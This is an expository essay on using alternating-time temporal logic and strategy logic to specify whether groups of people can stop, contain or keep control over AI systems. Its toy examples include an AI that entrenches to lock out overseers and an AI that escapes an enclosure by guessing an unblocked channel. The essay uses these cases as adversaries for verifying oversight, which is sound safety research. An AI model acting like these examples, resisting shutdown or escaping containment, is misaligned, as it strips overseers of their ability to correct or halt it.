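# Collective human control as coalition ability in alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic

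## What it means to say that people together keep control

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) and strategy logic are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about. Computer scientists built them to reason about systems whose parts act independently, such as processors that share a memory or a controller in an unpredictable environment. The basic statement of ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy (a rule for what each of them does in every situation) that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. Logicians call A a coalition, even if its members belong to no organisation and have never met.

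People make roughly this kind of claim about artificial intelligence. "Humans can still stop this system" names a group and an outcome, and it implies that the AI system cannot prevent that outcome. One can therefore let A be humanity, a government, or a safety board, let φ be "the system stops", and ask whether the formula is true. It is harder to say how much real control a true formula would amount to, and the English sentence is already ambiguous.

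### Is steering, could steer, would steer

To say that people together keep control can mean that someone is now watching what the system does and approving or correcting it. It can also mean that some group could stop the system if the group chose to, even if nobody is watching now, or that some group would stop it if the need arose. In a parliament, for example, a majority could vote a minister out of office on any sitting day. On most days nobody is trying to, and party loyalty may mean that the majority never would, however badly the minister behaved.

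Coalition logics formalise what a group could do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true when the members of A have a strategy that ensures φ, whether or not any of them is following it, has thought of it or would be willing to carry it out.

Control is defined here by what people could do, partly because few autonomous AI systems could meet a standard of constant steering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on AI safety research, accepts that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent that carries out long chains of actions. It asks for human decisions at set intervention points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, concentrates on systems with a human as "at most an occasional overseer", because those are the hardest to stop. Between intervention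 points, any control people have must consist in what they could do.

Official definitions also tend to treat control as an ability. The International AI Safety Report, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes it, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways.

A coalition formula describes what people can ensure, not whether they would do it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats a common distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. If an AI system locks the operators out, they have fewer options, and the formula may turn from true to false. If the operators merely stop paying attention, the formula can stay true, because the switch still works and they still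 have the authority to use it. It may become false later if the neglect leaves them without the skills or access that their strategy relies on.

In some cases, whether people have the ability to stop a system depends on how the goal φ is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. The organisation can achieve φ if φ is "the system stops", but not if φ is "the system stops and the services continue". The choice of φ determines whether ruinous consequences count as a lack of ability or as a reason not to use an ability one has, and whoever writes the formula has to make that choice openly.

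In ATL, saying that a group "could" stop a system means that the group has a strategy that guarantees success. A group may stop a system without such a strategy, through luck or because the system happened not to resist, so "could" is not simply a weaker version of "would".

### Setting goals and getting them

An agreed account of control would help us assess the formula. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even works that discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is or what exactly people would lose. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed existing definitions and found no consensus that a policymaker could act on. The definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, whether the term used is control or oversight, and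 whether a loss of control leaves any clear way back. A temporal logic can at least express the last of these differences.

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The definition applies to a person, a company or a research community, and it does not require anyone to control an AI system. Under this definition, people can lose control of their food supply because AI disrupts it, even if no AI has gained control of anything.

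Coalition ability expresses the part of the definition about achieving desired states. The formula φ describes those states, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that group A can bring them about whatever everyone else does. This differs from Chin and colleagues' definition in two ways. First, they exclude foregone conclusions. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, because it will happen whatever anyone does. In ATL, every coalition has a strategy for making the sun rise, so matching the definition requires an added condition, which ATL can express, that φ does not come about on every possible course of events. Second, Chin and colleagues let the context determine what counts as "reliably", so equipment that works 95% of the time may be reliable enough. In ATL, a single effective countermove by someone outside the coalition makes the formula false.

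The model leaves out how goals are set. Whoever writes the specification supplies φ, and the coalition has no part in choosing it. Yet Chin and colleagues list several ways in which an entity can lose control when setting goals. Its members may be unable to come together to choose anything, or they may choose self-defeating goals or cling to a goal they should have revised. Suppose an assembly has a strategy for shutting a system down and another for keeping it running, but is deadlocked over which to use. The formulas expressing these two abilities are both true, so someone who read only the formulas would conclude that the assembly controlled the outcome.

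Other formal proposals do something to protect how people form their goals, though not for coalitions. Corrigibility requires an AI system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant called "shutdown instructability". The ban on inappropriate influence protects how the overseer forms goals as well as how those goals are carried out. But the definition assumes a single overseer, so it does not address how many people decide together.

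*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures a person's power by how wide a range of possible goals the person could attain, so nobody has to know in advance which goals people will have. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), assigns a power of log₂ k to someone who can choose among k different goals and attain any of them with certainty, so two goals give a power of 1 and eight give 3. This approach comes closer to measuring the room people have for setting goals, but it combines individual people's power into a total, whereas a coalition formula can be true of a group even if none of its members could do anything alone.

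### Why the claim needs a world model

Even the achieving half is a claim about much more than the AI system. The clearest framework for such claims is guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes as an alternative to relying on tests. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally a proof that others can check or, failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation.

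The specification needs the world model because, without one, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs. It could prove that a program never prints a certain string, but not that the program never causes harm, because harm happens to people, who are not part of the output. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that relate inputs to outcomes in the modelled world.

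Specifying control requires a world model even more than specifying harm does. Whether "the ministry can halt this system" is true depends on who holds which credentials, whether other copies are running, and what the system can do in response. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware with a provably present remote kill switch as a relatively easy early target. A proof about the switch would be useful, but a definition of control must also specify which people can operate it and who could interfere. The world model must include those people and the actions open to them, or the formula has nothing to refer to.

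The framework allows a formula of this kind because Dalrymple and colleagues accept specifications in temporal logic, the family of logics for statements about what happens next, eventually or always. They name one probabilistic member, PCTL, which can express that an event has at least a given probability. ATL, another member, can express who is able to make an event happen.

Since nobody can predict people accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model give each human a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. This works well for requirements such as "the system injures nobody, whatever people do". But applied to "humanity can stop the system", it leads to the absurd conclusion that humanity can't, just because people might all do nothing. A control specification therefore has to separate a coalition of people from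 everyone else, which coalition logics are designed to do. The specification then requires that some combination of the coalition's behaviours works whatever everyone outside it does, including the AI system.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers first drew the distinction between what can and cannot be controlled in their work on machines. In supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1989, a machine moves among finitely many states, and only some of its transitions are controllable. For example, an operator can decide whether to start a press but not whether it jams. Given a set of safe states, the problem is to construct a controller that uses the controllable transitions to keep the machine in those states forever.

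In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, first presented in 1997 and published in full in 2002, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman observed that this problem and several others in computer science were games between a system and its environment. They introduced a logic that could express the game explicitly, which existing logics could not. In this logic, the formula ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe means that a machine is controllable, in the sense that the controller has a strategy that always keeps the state safe.

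Their best illustration is a memory system in which every processor should always be able to access a given memory cell. Engineers had specified this in an older logic, with a formula requiring that it always remain possible for the processor to read and write. But that formula is true even if access depends on all the other processors cooperating. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do. Alur and colleagues call the first property "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". The same distinction applies to AI. "It is possible that this system will shut down" may be true only because the system might cooperate, while "these people can shut it down" is true only if they can do so without the system's cooperation.

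Philosophers had already been working on logics of ability, including Brown's modal logic of ability and the "seeing to it that" logics of Belnap and Perloff. According to *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020), Marc Pauly's coalition logic arose independently of ATL at about the same time. Pauly's 2001 thesis is titled *Logic for Social Software*. Coalition logic describes what groups can force in a single round of a game, and ATL can be seen as coalition logic with added operators for what groups can force over many rounds. More than one version of strategy logic had appeared by 2010. Strategy logic lets a formula name strategies, so the formula can specify the order in which the parties choose and assign the same strategy to different agents.

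### What anyone has done with it

Nobody seems to have published an ATL or strategy logic specification of humanity's control over AI systems, but parts of one exist.

One of them is a real but small application to AI. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, modelled a network of personal AI assistants that gather data, train local models and pass them around a ring, each accepting or rejecting what its neighbour sends. They added an intruder that could either intercept models in transit or lie about the quality of its own model. They then used a model checker, a program that decides whether a formula holds in a model of a system, to test whether the intruder had a strategy to keep the quality of every honest assistant's model at or below some level k after sharing. The program could only approximate the answers because the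 agents see only part of what is going on, and Kurpiewski and colleagues call the results preliminary. The coalition in their formulas contains only the intruder. The same program had earlier been used to verify Selene, a voting protocol in real use, so the method also applies to procedures that people take part in.

Work on accountability applies the same notion of ability to past outcomes. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) follows recent literature in counting an agent responsible for a bad outcome if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what others did. In its example, two factories dump pollutant into a river, and the pollutant from either one is enough to kill the fish. Neither factory is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish alone, although the two together could have. By the same reasoning, if a group could have stopped an AI system but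 no member could have done so alone, no member would be responsible for the failure to stop it.

Other logicians have studied how agents gain and lose powers. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) identifies control with owning certain variables, which an agent can set or give away. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL so that formulas can describe granting agents new actions and revoking old ones. Both would be useful for describing an institution that delegates tasks to an AI system and may want to take them back, though neither paper is about such an institution.

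The gap is widest for the AI systems now in use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents built on large language models. It defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about the plan an agent produces, with no operator for stating who can enforce the property. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), model checking against strategic logics is well established for older kinds of multi-agent system, but nobody appears to have applied it to the protocols by which language-model agents negotiate. That paper's own method checks only individual messages as they pass.

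*Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) suggests ATL-style models for people and AI systems acting together. It warns that these models would need adapting, because they assume that agents follow their strategies rationally and people are less predictable, but it does not adapt them. The proposal in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) comes closest to a control specification for a government. It works out by hand, without ATL, which coalitions of AI agents could defeat a lawful order to stop a computation.

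## The game model and the operator "this group can ensure"

Two officials may each have a stop button and still be unable to stop an AI system. Whether they can stop it depends on what pressing the buttons does and on what the system and their colleagues do at the same moment. Alur and colleagues evaluate ATL formulas in a model that records these things, called a concurrent game structure. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) still counts ATL and ATL*, an extension that allows more complicated goals, among the most widely used formalisms for reasoning about multi-agent systems.

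### Agents, states and moves

A concurrent game structure has finitely many agents and finitely many states. Each state is labeled with the basic facts that hold in it, such as "the system has stopped". In each state, every agent has at least one move, and all agents choose their moves at the same time. A transition function gives the next state for each combination of moves. If the agents play forever, they produce an infinite sequence of states, called a path.

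The transition function determines the next state from a complete combination of all the agents' actions. Listing the states that each agent can bring about separately would be simpler, but *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) explains why that isn't enough. Agent 1 may be able to bring about one state and agent 2 another, and the lists don't specify what happens if both act at once.

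The stop committee is a structure small enough to check by hand. Three officials, numbered 1, 2 and 3, oversee an AI system, and two of them must press stop at the same time to halt it. The structure has three states, called run, stopped and lockout. In run, each official either presses or waits, while the AI either complies or entrenches, which means putting itself beyond the reach of the buttons. Two or more presses lead to stopped, whatever the AI does. With fewer presses, entrenching leads to lockout and complying leads back to run. Stopped and lockout are permanent because each agent has only one move there, and it changes nothing.

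| Officials who press | Ways to choose them | Next state if the AI complies | Next state if the AI entrenches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | run | lockout |
| One | 3 | run | lockout |
| Two | 3 | stopped | stopped |
| Three | 1 | stopped | stopped |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of moves in run. Eight lead to stopped, four to lockout and four back to run.

The table assumes that the switch lets two presses beat an attempt to entrench made at the same moment. If entrenching won instead, even all three officials together could not be sure of stopping the system, because the AI could entrench in the first round. Whoever writes the model has to find out which is true of the real equipment.

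### When the formula is true

A strategy for an agent is a rule that gives a move for every finite history of states, chosen from the moves the agent has in the last state of that history. A joint strategy for a coalition A contains one such rule for each member. Its outcomes from a state q are all the paths that start at q and can occur while the members follow their rules and everyone else does anything open to them. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at q if A has at least one joint strategy for which φ holds on every outcome. In symbols, writing F_A for a joint strategy and out(q, F_A) for its outcomes:

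q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if there is an F_A such that every path in out(q, F_A) satisfies φ.

A path satisfies Xp if p holds in its second state, Fp if p holds in at least one state, and Gp if p holds in every state.

If officials 1 and 2 both follow the rule "press" from run, the path is run, stopped, stopped, and so on forever, whatever official 3 and the AI do. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped is true in run. The rule ignores history. Alur and colleagues point out that in ATL, though not in ATL*, a coalition that can succeed at all can succeed with a strategy that depends only on the current state.

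"Alternating-time Temporal Logic" also describes the truth condition as a game between two imaginary players. In each round, a protagonist picks moves for the members of A, and then an antagonist picks moves for everyone else. The coalition therefore has to commit to its moves without knowing what the others are doing in the same round. The antagonist ensures that the coalition's plan works against every combination of moves the others could make, whether or not they are hostile or working together.

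The operator generalizes "on every path" and "on some path", which are the cases where the coalition is empty or includes everyone. The empty coalition has no moves to choose, so its outcomes are all the paths from q, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every one of them. If everyone is in the coalition, a joint strategy fixes every move and leaves exactly one path, so ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on some path. In the stop committee, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F stopped is false in run because the officials might wait forever, while ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F lockout is true because the officials could wait while the AI entrenches.

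Before ATL, branching-time logics offered only two options, "on every path" and "on some path". *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains that those logics express how a system's state evolves, but that when autonomous agents are involved, people usually want to know who can direct it. ATL adds the coalitions between nobody and everybody, so a formula can specify which agents have that ability.

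### Giving every choice an owner

The world models of guaranteed safe AI do not attach choices to named agents. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterminism, a set of possibilities that the verifier must check in full. In ATL, such a requirement begins with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, which means that it must hold on every path, whatever the agents do. To make a claim about control, a modeller must attach each open choice to a named agent, so that the formula can treat the coalition's choices differently from the rest.

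If the model didn't record who makes each choice, the stop committee would be just a diagram with three arrows leaving the run state, one to each state. The diagram would show that the system may or may not stop, but not whether two officials are enough to stop it or whether the AI has a veto.

Even the complete set of possible histories doesn't determine who can do what. Alur and colleagues show this with a process that sets a variable x and an environment that sets a variable y, each true or false. In one version, the environment must choose y independently of what the process is doing to x. In a second version, it can make y depend on the new value of x. The same sequences of values can occur in both, so someone studying logs of the two systems, however long, might be unable to tell them apart. But the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second version, where it can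 copy the new value of x.

In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier checks that a particular AI system meets the specification. In the game, the AI is one more agent outside the coalition, and the formula has to hold for every move it might make. ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped therefore doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or on whether anyone can trust it. But the modeller must have listed everything the AI could do. If the real AI has a third move, such as cutting the cable to the buttons, a proof about the two-move version gives little assurance about the real system.

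If a component can ensure a result against every possible environment, it keeps that ability when engineers build it into a larger system. Alur and colleagues contrast this with a result that is merely possible when the component runs alone, which may become impossible once other parts are present. For a safety board, this means that new AI agents need not invalidate the proof, as long as they can do only what the model already allowed for.

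The standard models assume that the moves of all agents together always have a unique outcome, one of three built-in assumptions that *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies. A button that sometimes fails violates this assumption. The usual remedy is to add an agent, often called nature, whose moves decide whether the button works. Since nature is not in the coalition, a one-in-a-million failure makes ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped false, just as a dead button would. This may be too strict for some uses, and probabilistic versions of the logic can relax it.

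### Computing who can stop the system

A program can find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F stopped is true without trying strategies one at a time, by using an operation that Alur and colleagues call Pre. For a coalition A and a set of states S, Pre(A, S) is the set of states where the members of A have some combination of moves that puts the next state in S, whatever moves the others make.

The program starts from the states where the goal already holds and works backwards. It adds the states from which A can force the goal in one step, then those from which A can force a step into the enlarged set, and so on. When a round adds nothing new, the set is a fixed point and the program halts. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, give the equation behind this procedure. For the goal F stopped it amounts to finding the smallest set Z such that

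Z = {stopped} ∪ Pre(A, Z).

For officials 1 and 2 the calculation takes two rounds.

| Round | Set so far | Pre({1,2}, set so far) | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped | run, stopped | run |
| 2 | run, stopped | run, stopped | nothing |

In round 1, the program checks the state run and tries the combination in which officials 1 and 2 both press. Official 3 and the AI have four combinations of moves between them, and all four lead to stopped, so the program adds run to the set, which already contains stopped. It never adds lockout, because lockout's only successor is itself. The formula is therefore true in run and stopped and false in lockout.

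Longer procedures need more rounds. If two presses led only to a warning state, and halting the system from there took two more, round 1 would add the warning state and round 2 would add run.

Official 1 alone cannot ensure that the system stops. If 1 presses, the other three agents have eight combinations of moves. Six lead to stopped, because official 2 or 3 or both press as well. In the other two, both colleagues wait, and the system either keeps running or locks them out. If 1 waits, some combinations also fail. Since neither move leads to stopped against every combination, run is not in Pre({1}, {stopped}). The first round therefore adds nothing, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F stopped is true only once the system has already stopped.

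This failure would occur even if the AI could only comply, because officials 2 and 3 could still wait forever, and the operator makes no distinction between an absent colleague and an opponent. Alur and colleagues' fairness constraints can soften this by excluding paths on which an agent neglects a certain move forever. Suppose official 2 is sure to press sooner or later for as long as the system runs. Then official 1 could press in every round until official 2 joined in, which would stop an AI that could only comply. The assumption doesn't help against an AI that can entrench, since official 2 may not press until after the lockout.

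For goals with G, the program works in the other direction. It starts with all states where the condition holds and removes those from which the coalition can't force the next state to stay in the set. For example, officials 1 and 2 can avoid lockout forever from run, because pressing leads to stopped, which is permanent. The work grows in proportion to the size of the structure and the length of the formula, though realistic structures can be enormous.

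### How the powers of groups combine

What one group can do has consequences for what other groups can do, whatever the details of the model. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, studies these consequences by recording, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes it can force. To force a set means to guarantee that the result will be one of its members, without necessarily being able to choose which. In run, the smallest sets of next states that the groups in the stop committee can force are these:

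| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force |
|---|---|
| One official | {run, stopped, lockout} |
| The AI, alone or with one official | {run, stopped} or {stopped, lockout} |
| Two or three officials | {stopped} or {run, lockout} |
| The AI with two or three officials | {run}, {stopped} or {lockout} |

One of Pauly's principles is that a coalition can ensure anything that a smaller coalition inside it can ensure. The original members keep their strategy, which already worked whatever the newcomers did as outsiders. Two of the officials can stop the system, so all three can. The claim "this group can ensure φ" therefore gets weaker as the group gets larger. For example, "the three officials can stop it" follows from "officials 1 and 2 can stop it", but the converse may not hold.

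Disjoint coalitions can also combine their powers. If one can force the outcome into a set X and the other can force it into a set Y, the two together can force it into the overlap of X and Y. Officials 1 and 2 can force {run, lockout} by waiting. The AI can force {run, stopped} by complying. The overlap is {run}, so the three together can keep the system running for another round, which neither the two officials nor the AI could guarantee alone.

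This principle gives only a minimum, and for collective control, what a coalition can force beyond that minimum matters more. Neither official alone can force anything beyond the trivial set of all three states. The overlap of their two sets is that same trivial set, so the principle guarantees the pair nothing more, yet together they can force {stopped}. Pauly proves that a single round in which coalitions never achieve more than their individual members must be a dictatorship, where one agent determines the result. So in any institution without a dictator, auditing each member's powers separately will miss some of what the members can do together.

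Groups of the same size can also differ greatly in what they can ensure. Pauly describes a body of six in which a subcommittee, members 2, 3 and 4, chooses by majority between two versions of a law. The whole body then votes, the chair, member 1, breaks ties, and a rejected law goes back to the subcommittee. Members 1, 2 and 3 can get either version passed. Members 1, 4 and 5 can ensure that some version passes, or block every version forever, but they can't choose which one passes. The subcommittee can choose the version put to the vote but can't prevent endless rejection. Members 4, 5 and 6 can guarantee almost nothing.

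The principle about combining powers relies on another assumption that *A minimal coalition logic* identifies, namely that actions available to two separate groups are always available together. If officials 1 and 2 shared a single console, either could press, but not both. A model that gave each an independent button would then include a joint power they don't have. The paper develops a logic without this assumption, but someone using ordinary ATL has to build the shared console into the transition function, for example by making two presses at that console count as one.

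### Control that nobody has

Two groups with no members in common can't each ensure an outcome that contradicts the other's, because by combining their powers they could force both at once. For example, if officials 1 and 2 can ensure that the next state is stopped, then official 3 and the AI can't ensure that it is something else. A proof that a group can ensure φ is therefore also a proof that the others can't prevent φ.

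If a group can't ensure φ, it doesn't follow in general that the others can prevent it. The inference holds in the stop committee because, for every group and every set of next states, either the group can force the result into that set or everyone else can keep it out. A game with two agents is enough to show that the inference can fail elsewhere.

In the channel-guessing game, an AI can leave its enclosure by a left or a right channel, and a human overseer can block one of the two. Both choose at the same time. The AI stays contained if the human blocks the channel it takes, and otherwise it escapes. Whichever channel the human blocks, the AI might take the other, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X contained is false. The human might also block whichever channel the AI takes, so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X escaped is false too. Game theorists call this structure matching pennies, and Alur and colleagues use an abstract version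 to make the same point.

The human's inability to ensure containment doesn't imply that the AI can ensure escape, because the two claims order their quantifiers differently. If the human can't ensure containment, then for each block there is a way out, which may differ from block to block. To ensure escape, the AI would need a single choice that gets past both blocks, and it has none. Playing the game every day doesn't help either side. For any schedule of blocks there is a sequence of choices that gets out on the first day, and for any schedule of attempts there is a sequence of blocks that stops them all. Choosing at random would give each side a chance of success but no guarantee.

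Game theorists call a game determined if one side or the other can always force the result. Alur and colleagues note that games in which the agents take turns are determined, so the gap comes from simultaneous choice. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) shows that if every single step of a two-sided game is determined, so is the whole game, however long it lasts. A modeller who wants to know whether control could belong to nobody can therefore look, one state at a time, for steps that are not determined. The channel-guessing game has such a step in its only real state, and the stop committee has none.

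The gap closes if one side chooses after seeing the other's move. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, add an order of moves to the operator, so that later agents see earlier choices in the same round. For any fixed order, exactly one side can force the result. If the AI moves first, the human can ensure containment by blocking the channel it has taken, and if the human moves first, the AI can ensure escape by taking the open channel. Newman and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether the later agent sees only the earlier moves or knows the earlier agent's whole strategy. A filter that inspects traffic before deciding what to block gives the human the last move, while a blocking schedule that the AI can read gives it to the AI. The officials in the stop committee don't face this problem, because two presses work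 even if the AI anticipates them.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, calls the position of both players in such a game "full inability", since neither can force the result or its opposite. Wang suggests it as a standard for containment because an AI that can't force a breach might still be able to guarantee that no breach occurs and use that ability as leverage. The channel-guessing game counts heavily against this proposal. The AI in that game fully meets the standard but may still get out on any day. The standard also forbids an ability that designers presumably want the AI to have. In the stop committee, the AI can guarantee, by complying, that the next state is not lockout, and a system that could not guarantee this would be more dangerous.

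Full inability describes one way of losing control. Suppose the enclosure at first has only a left channel, which the human can block, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X contained is true. An update then opens a right channel, but the human can still block only one, so the formula becomes false. The human has lost control over containment. The AI has gained a move but still cannot ensure its escape, so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X escaped remains false, as it was before the update.

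The definition of control that Chin and colleagues give allows for such losses. One cause they describe is a lack of requisite variety, the cybernetics term for enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way of a goal. One block is too little against two channels, and a court's usual capacity for checking evidence is too little against a flood of AI-generated fakes. No one has to intend the loss. The operator covers every move the AI could make, so a system that enters the open channel by accident makes the human's formula false, just as one that plans to escape does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also accepts that a merely unpredictable AI can cause a loss of control, but it leaves such cases out of its assessment to concentrate on systems that seek power.

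*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes two official definitions that allow for cases where nobody has control. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the International AI Safety Report refers to systems operating "outside of anyone's control". Neither requires that the AI has taken over. An evaluator who tested only whether the AI could reliably break out of its enclosure would get the same reassuring answer before and after the second channel opened. To notice that the human had lost control, the evaluator would have to test what the human can ensure.

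## Formulas for having, keeping and losing control

People who can ensure something today may not be able to ensure it next year. ATL can express both present and future ability, because a formula about ability can be part of another formula. If H is the group of all three officials in the stop committee, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped is true in some states and false in others, like the basic fact "the system has stopped", so one can ask who is able to keep it true.

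### Having control and keeping it

| Formula | Meaning | In run |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped | The officials can stop the system in the next step | true |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped | The officials can act so that they are always able to stop it in the next step | true |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped) | The officials can keep the system running and always remain able to stop it | false |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped | Whatever anyone does, the officials never lose the ability to stop it | false |

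The officials have control now, because all three can press. They can also guarantee that they keep it, but only by stopping the system in the first round. If two or more press in that round, the system stops for good, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped is trivially true from then on. If fewer press, the AI may entrench, and in lockout the officials no longer have control.

Requiring the system to keep running rules out this solution and makes the formula false, because two presses end the run, and with fewer presses the AI can end it by entrenching. So people may have an ability today that they can't keep without using it. The officials can stop the system without the AI's cooperation, but they need its cooperation to keep that ability in reserve. With the AI's help they can do so, since ⟨⟨1,2,AI⟩⟩G(run and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped) is true. If officials 1 and 2 wait and the AI complies, the system stays in run whatever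 official 3 does.

*Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) gives an example in which an agent keeps an ability only by not using it. She can take a shared resource for one moment, after which she can never have it again. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p, where p means that she holds the resource, seems to express what she wants, which is to be able to take the resource whenever she needs it. But it is true only because she could leave the resource alone forever. The same form of words is true of the officials, who keep their power only by using it. A reader who finds "they can always keep the ability to stop it" in a safety case therefore needs to know which strategy makes it true.

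⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is stronger, because ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped has to hold throughout every path, including those on which the officials are careless. It has the same form as Alur and colleagues' requirement for access to a memory cell. It is false in the stop committee, since everyone might wait while the AI entrenches. People worried about passive loss of control, where overseers stop paying attention, need this formula. Engineers could make it true by removing the AI's power to entrench, so that the officials would keep their switch however long they neglected it.

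A more modest remedy is to add an alarm. Entrenching then leads to a new state, alarm, instead of straight to lockout. In this state, two presses still stop the system, and fewer let the lockout go through. The officials can follow the rule "wait while the system runs, press when the alarm sounds". On every path that this rule allows, they can stop the system in the next step, and they no longer have to shut down an AI that complies. The last two formulas in the table stay false, because the AI can still end the run and the officials can still fail to respond to the alarm.

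### Vetoes, and what the AI can't do alone

A group has a veto over an outcome if it can prevent that outcome. Any two officials have a veto over stopping the system. ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G not stopped is true in run, because if 1 and 2 wait forever, official 3 can supply only one press. The AI has no such veto, since two presses stop the system whatever the AI does. But ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X not run is true, because the AI can entrench, which ensures that the next state is either stopped or lockout. The AI therefore has a veto over continued operation under supervision, so the officials can't keep their control without using it.

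The formula not ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F lockout means that the AI alone can't lock the officials out. It is true in run, since two officials might press. This is weak reassurance, because none of the four agents can force a lockout alone, yet one still happens if the officials wait and the AI entrenches. Alur and colleagues point out that, in general, such a condition on every component is necessary but not sufficient for the whole system always to stay within bounds.

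The choice between X and F matters here too. *A Logic of Inability* (2026), for example, uses coalition logic, so it covers only a single step. An AI that must copy a password before it can lock anyone out cannot force a lockout in one step, so it would pass an audit based on the one-step formula, even though it may well be able to force a lockout in two.

### Control in both directions

In the state stopped, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped is true although the officials have nothing left to decide. The empty coalition could "ensure" as much. A better formula for being in control requires ability in both directions:

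⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ not φ.

*Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* defines control as the power to make a statement true and the power to make it false. Wang calls this full control. In the run state, the officials have full control over whether the next state is stopped, since they can press or wait. In the stopped state, they can ensure only that the system is stopped. In the lockout state, they can ensure only that it isn't, which Wang calls "adverse determination".

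Two-way control is closer to the definition that Chin and colleagues give, in which choosing a goal matters as much as achieving it. It excludes foregone conclusions without a separate condition, because nobody can ensure the opposite of something inevitable. It also excludes a group that can bring about only one result. For example, a regulator whose every available action ends in a shutdown can guarantee a shutdown, but it can't decide whether there should be one. A group that can't make up its mind, such as a deadlocked assembly, may still satisfy the formula.

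A coalition that controls whether φ is true may not control what happens when φ is false. *Value Coalition Logic* (2026) shows that a coalition may be able to force a variable into a set of values without being able to force any particular value in that set, because the final value can depend on how the other agents respond. If the officials wait, the next state is not stopped, but the AI determines whether it is run or lockout. The officials have two-way control over stopping but cannot ensure running. A specification should therefore name the alternative people want instead of only negating φ.

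Control over a compound goal can depend on facts the agent cannot influence. In *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control*, an agent that can set p controls "p and q" whenever q is true, even if it has no influence over q. Similarly, a ministry with a working off switch has two-way control over "the system stops and the hospitals stay open" as long as the hospitals have a backup. If the backup fails, the ministry loses that control, even though the switch has not changed.

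If a group has full control over φ, everyone else has what Wang calls full inability. The converse does not hold. In the channel-guessing game, a human blocks one of two channels while the AI picks one to leave by, and both players have full inability.

### Losing control

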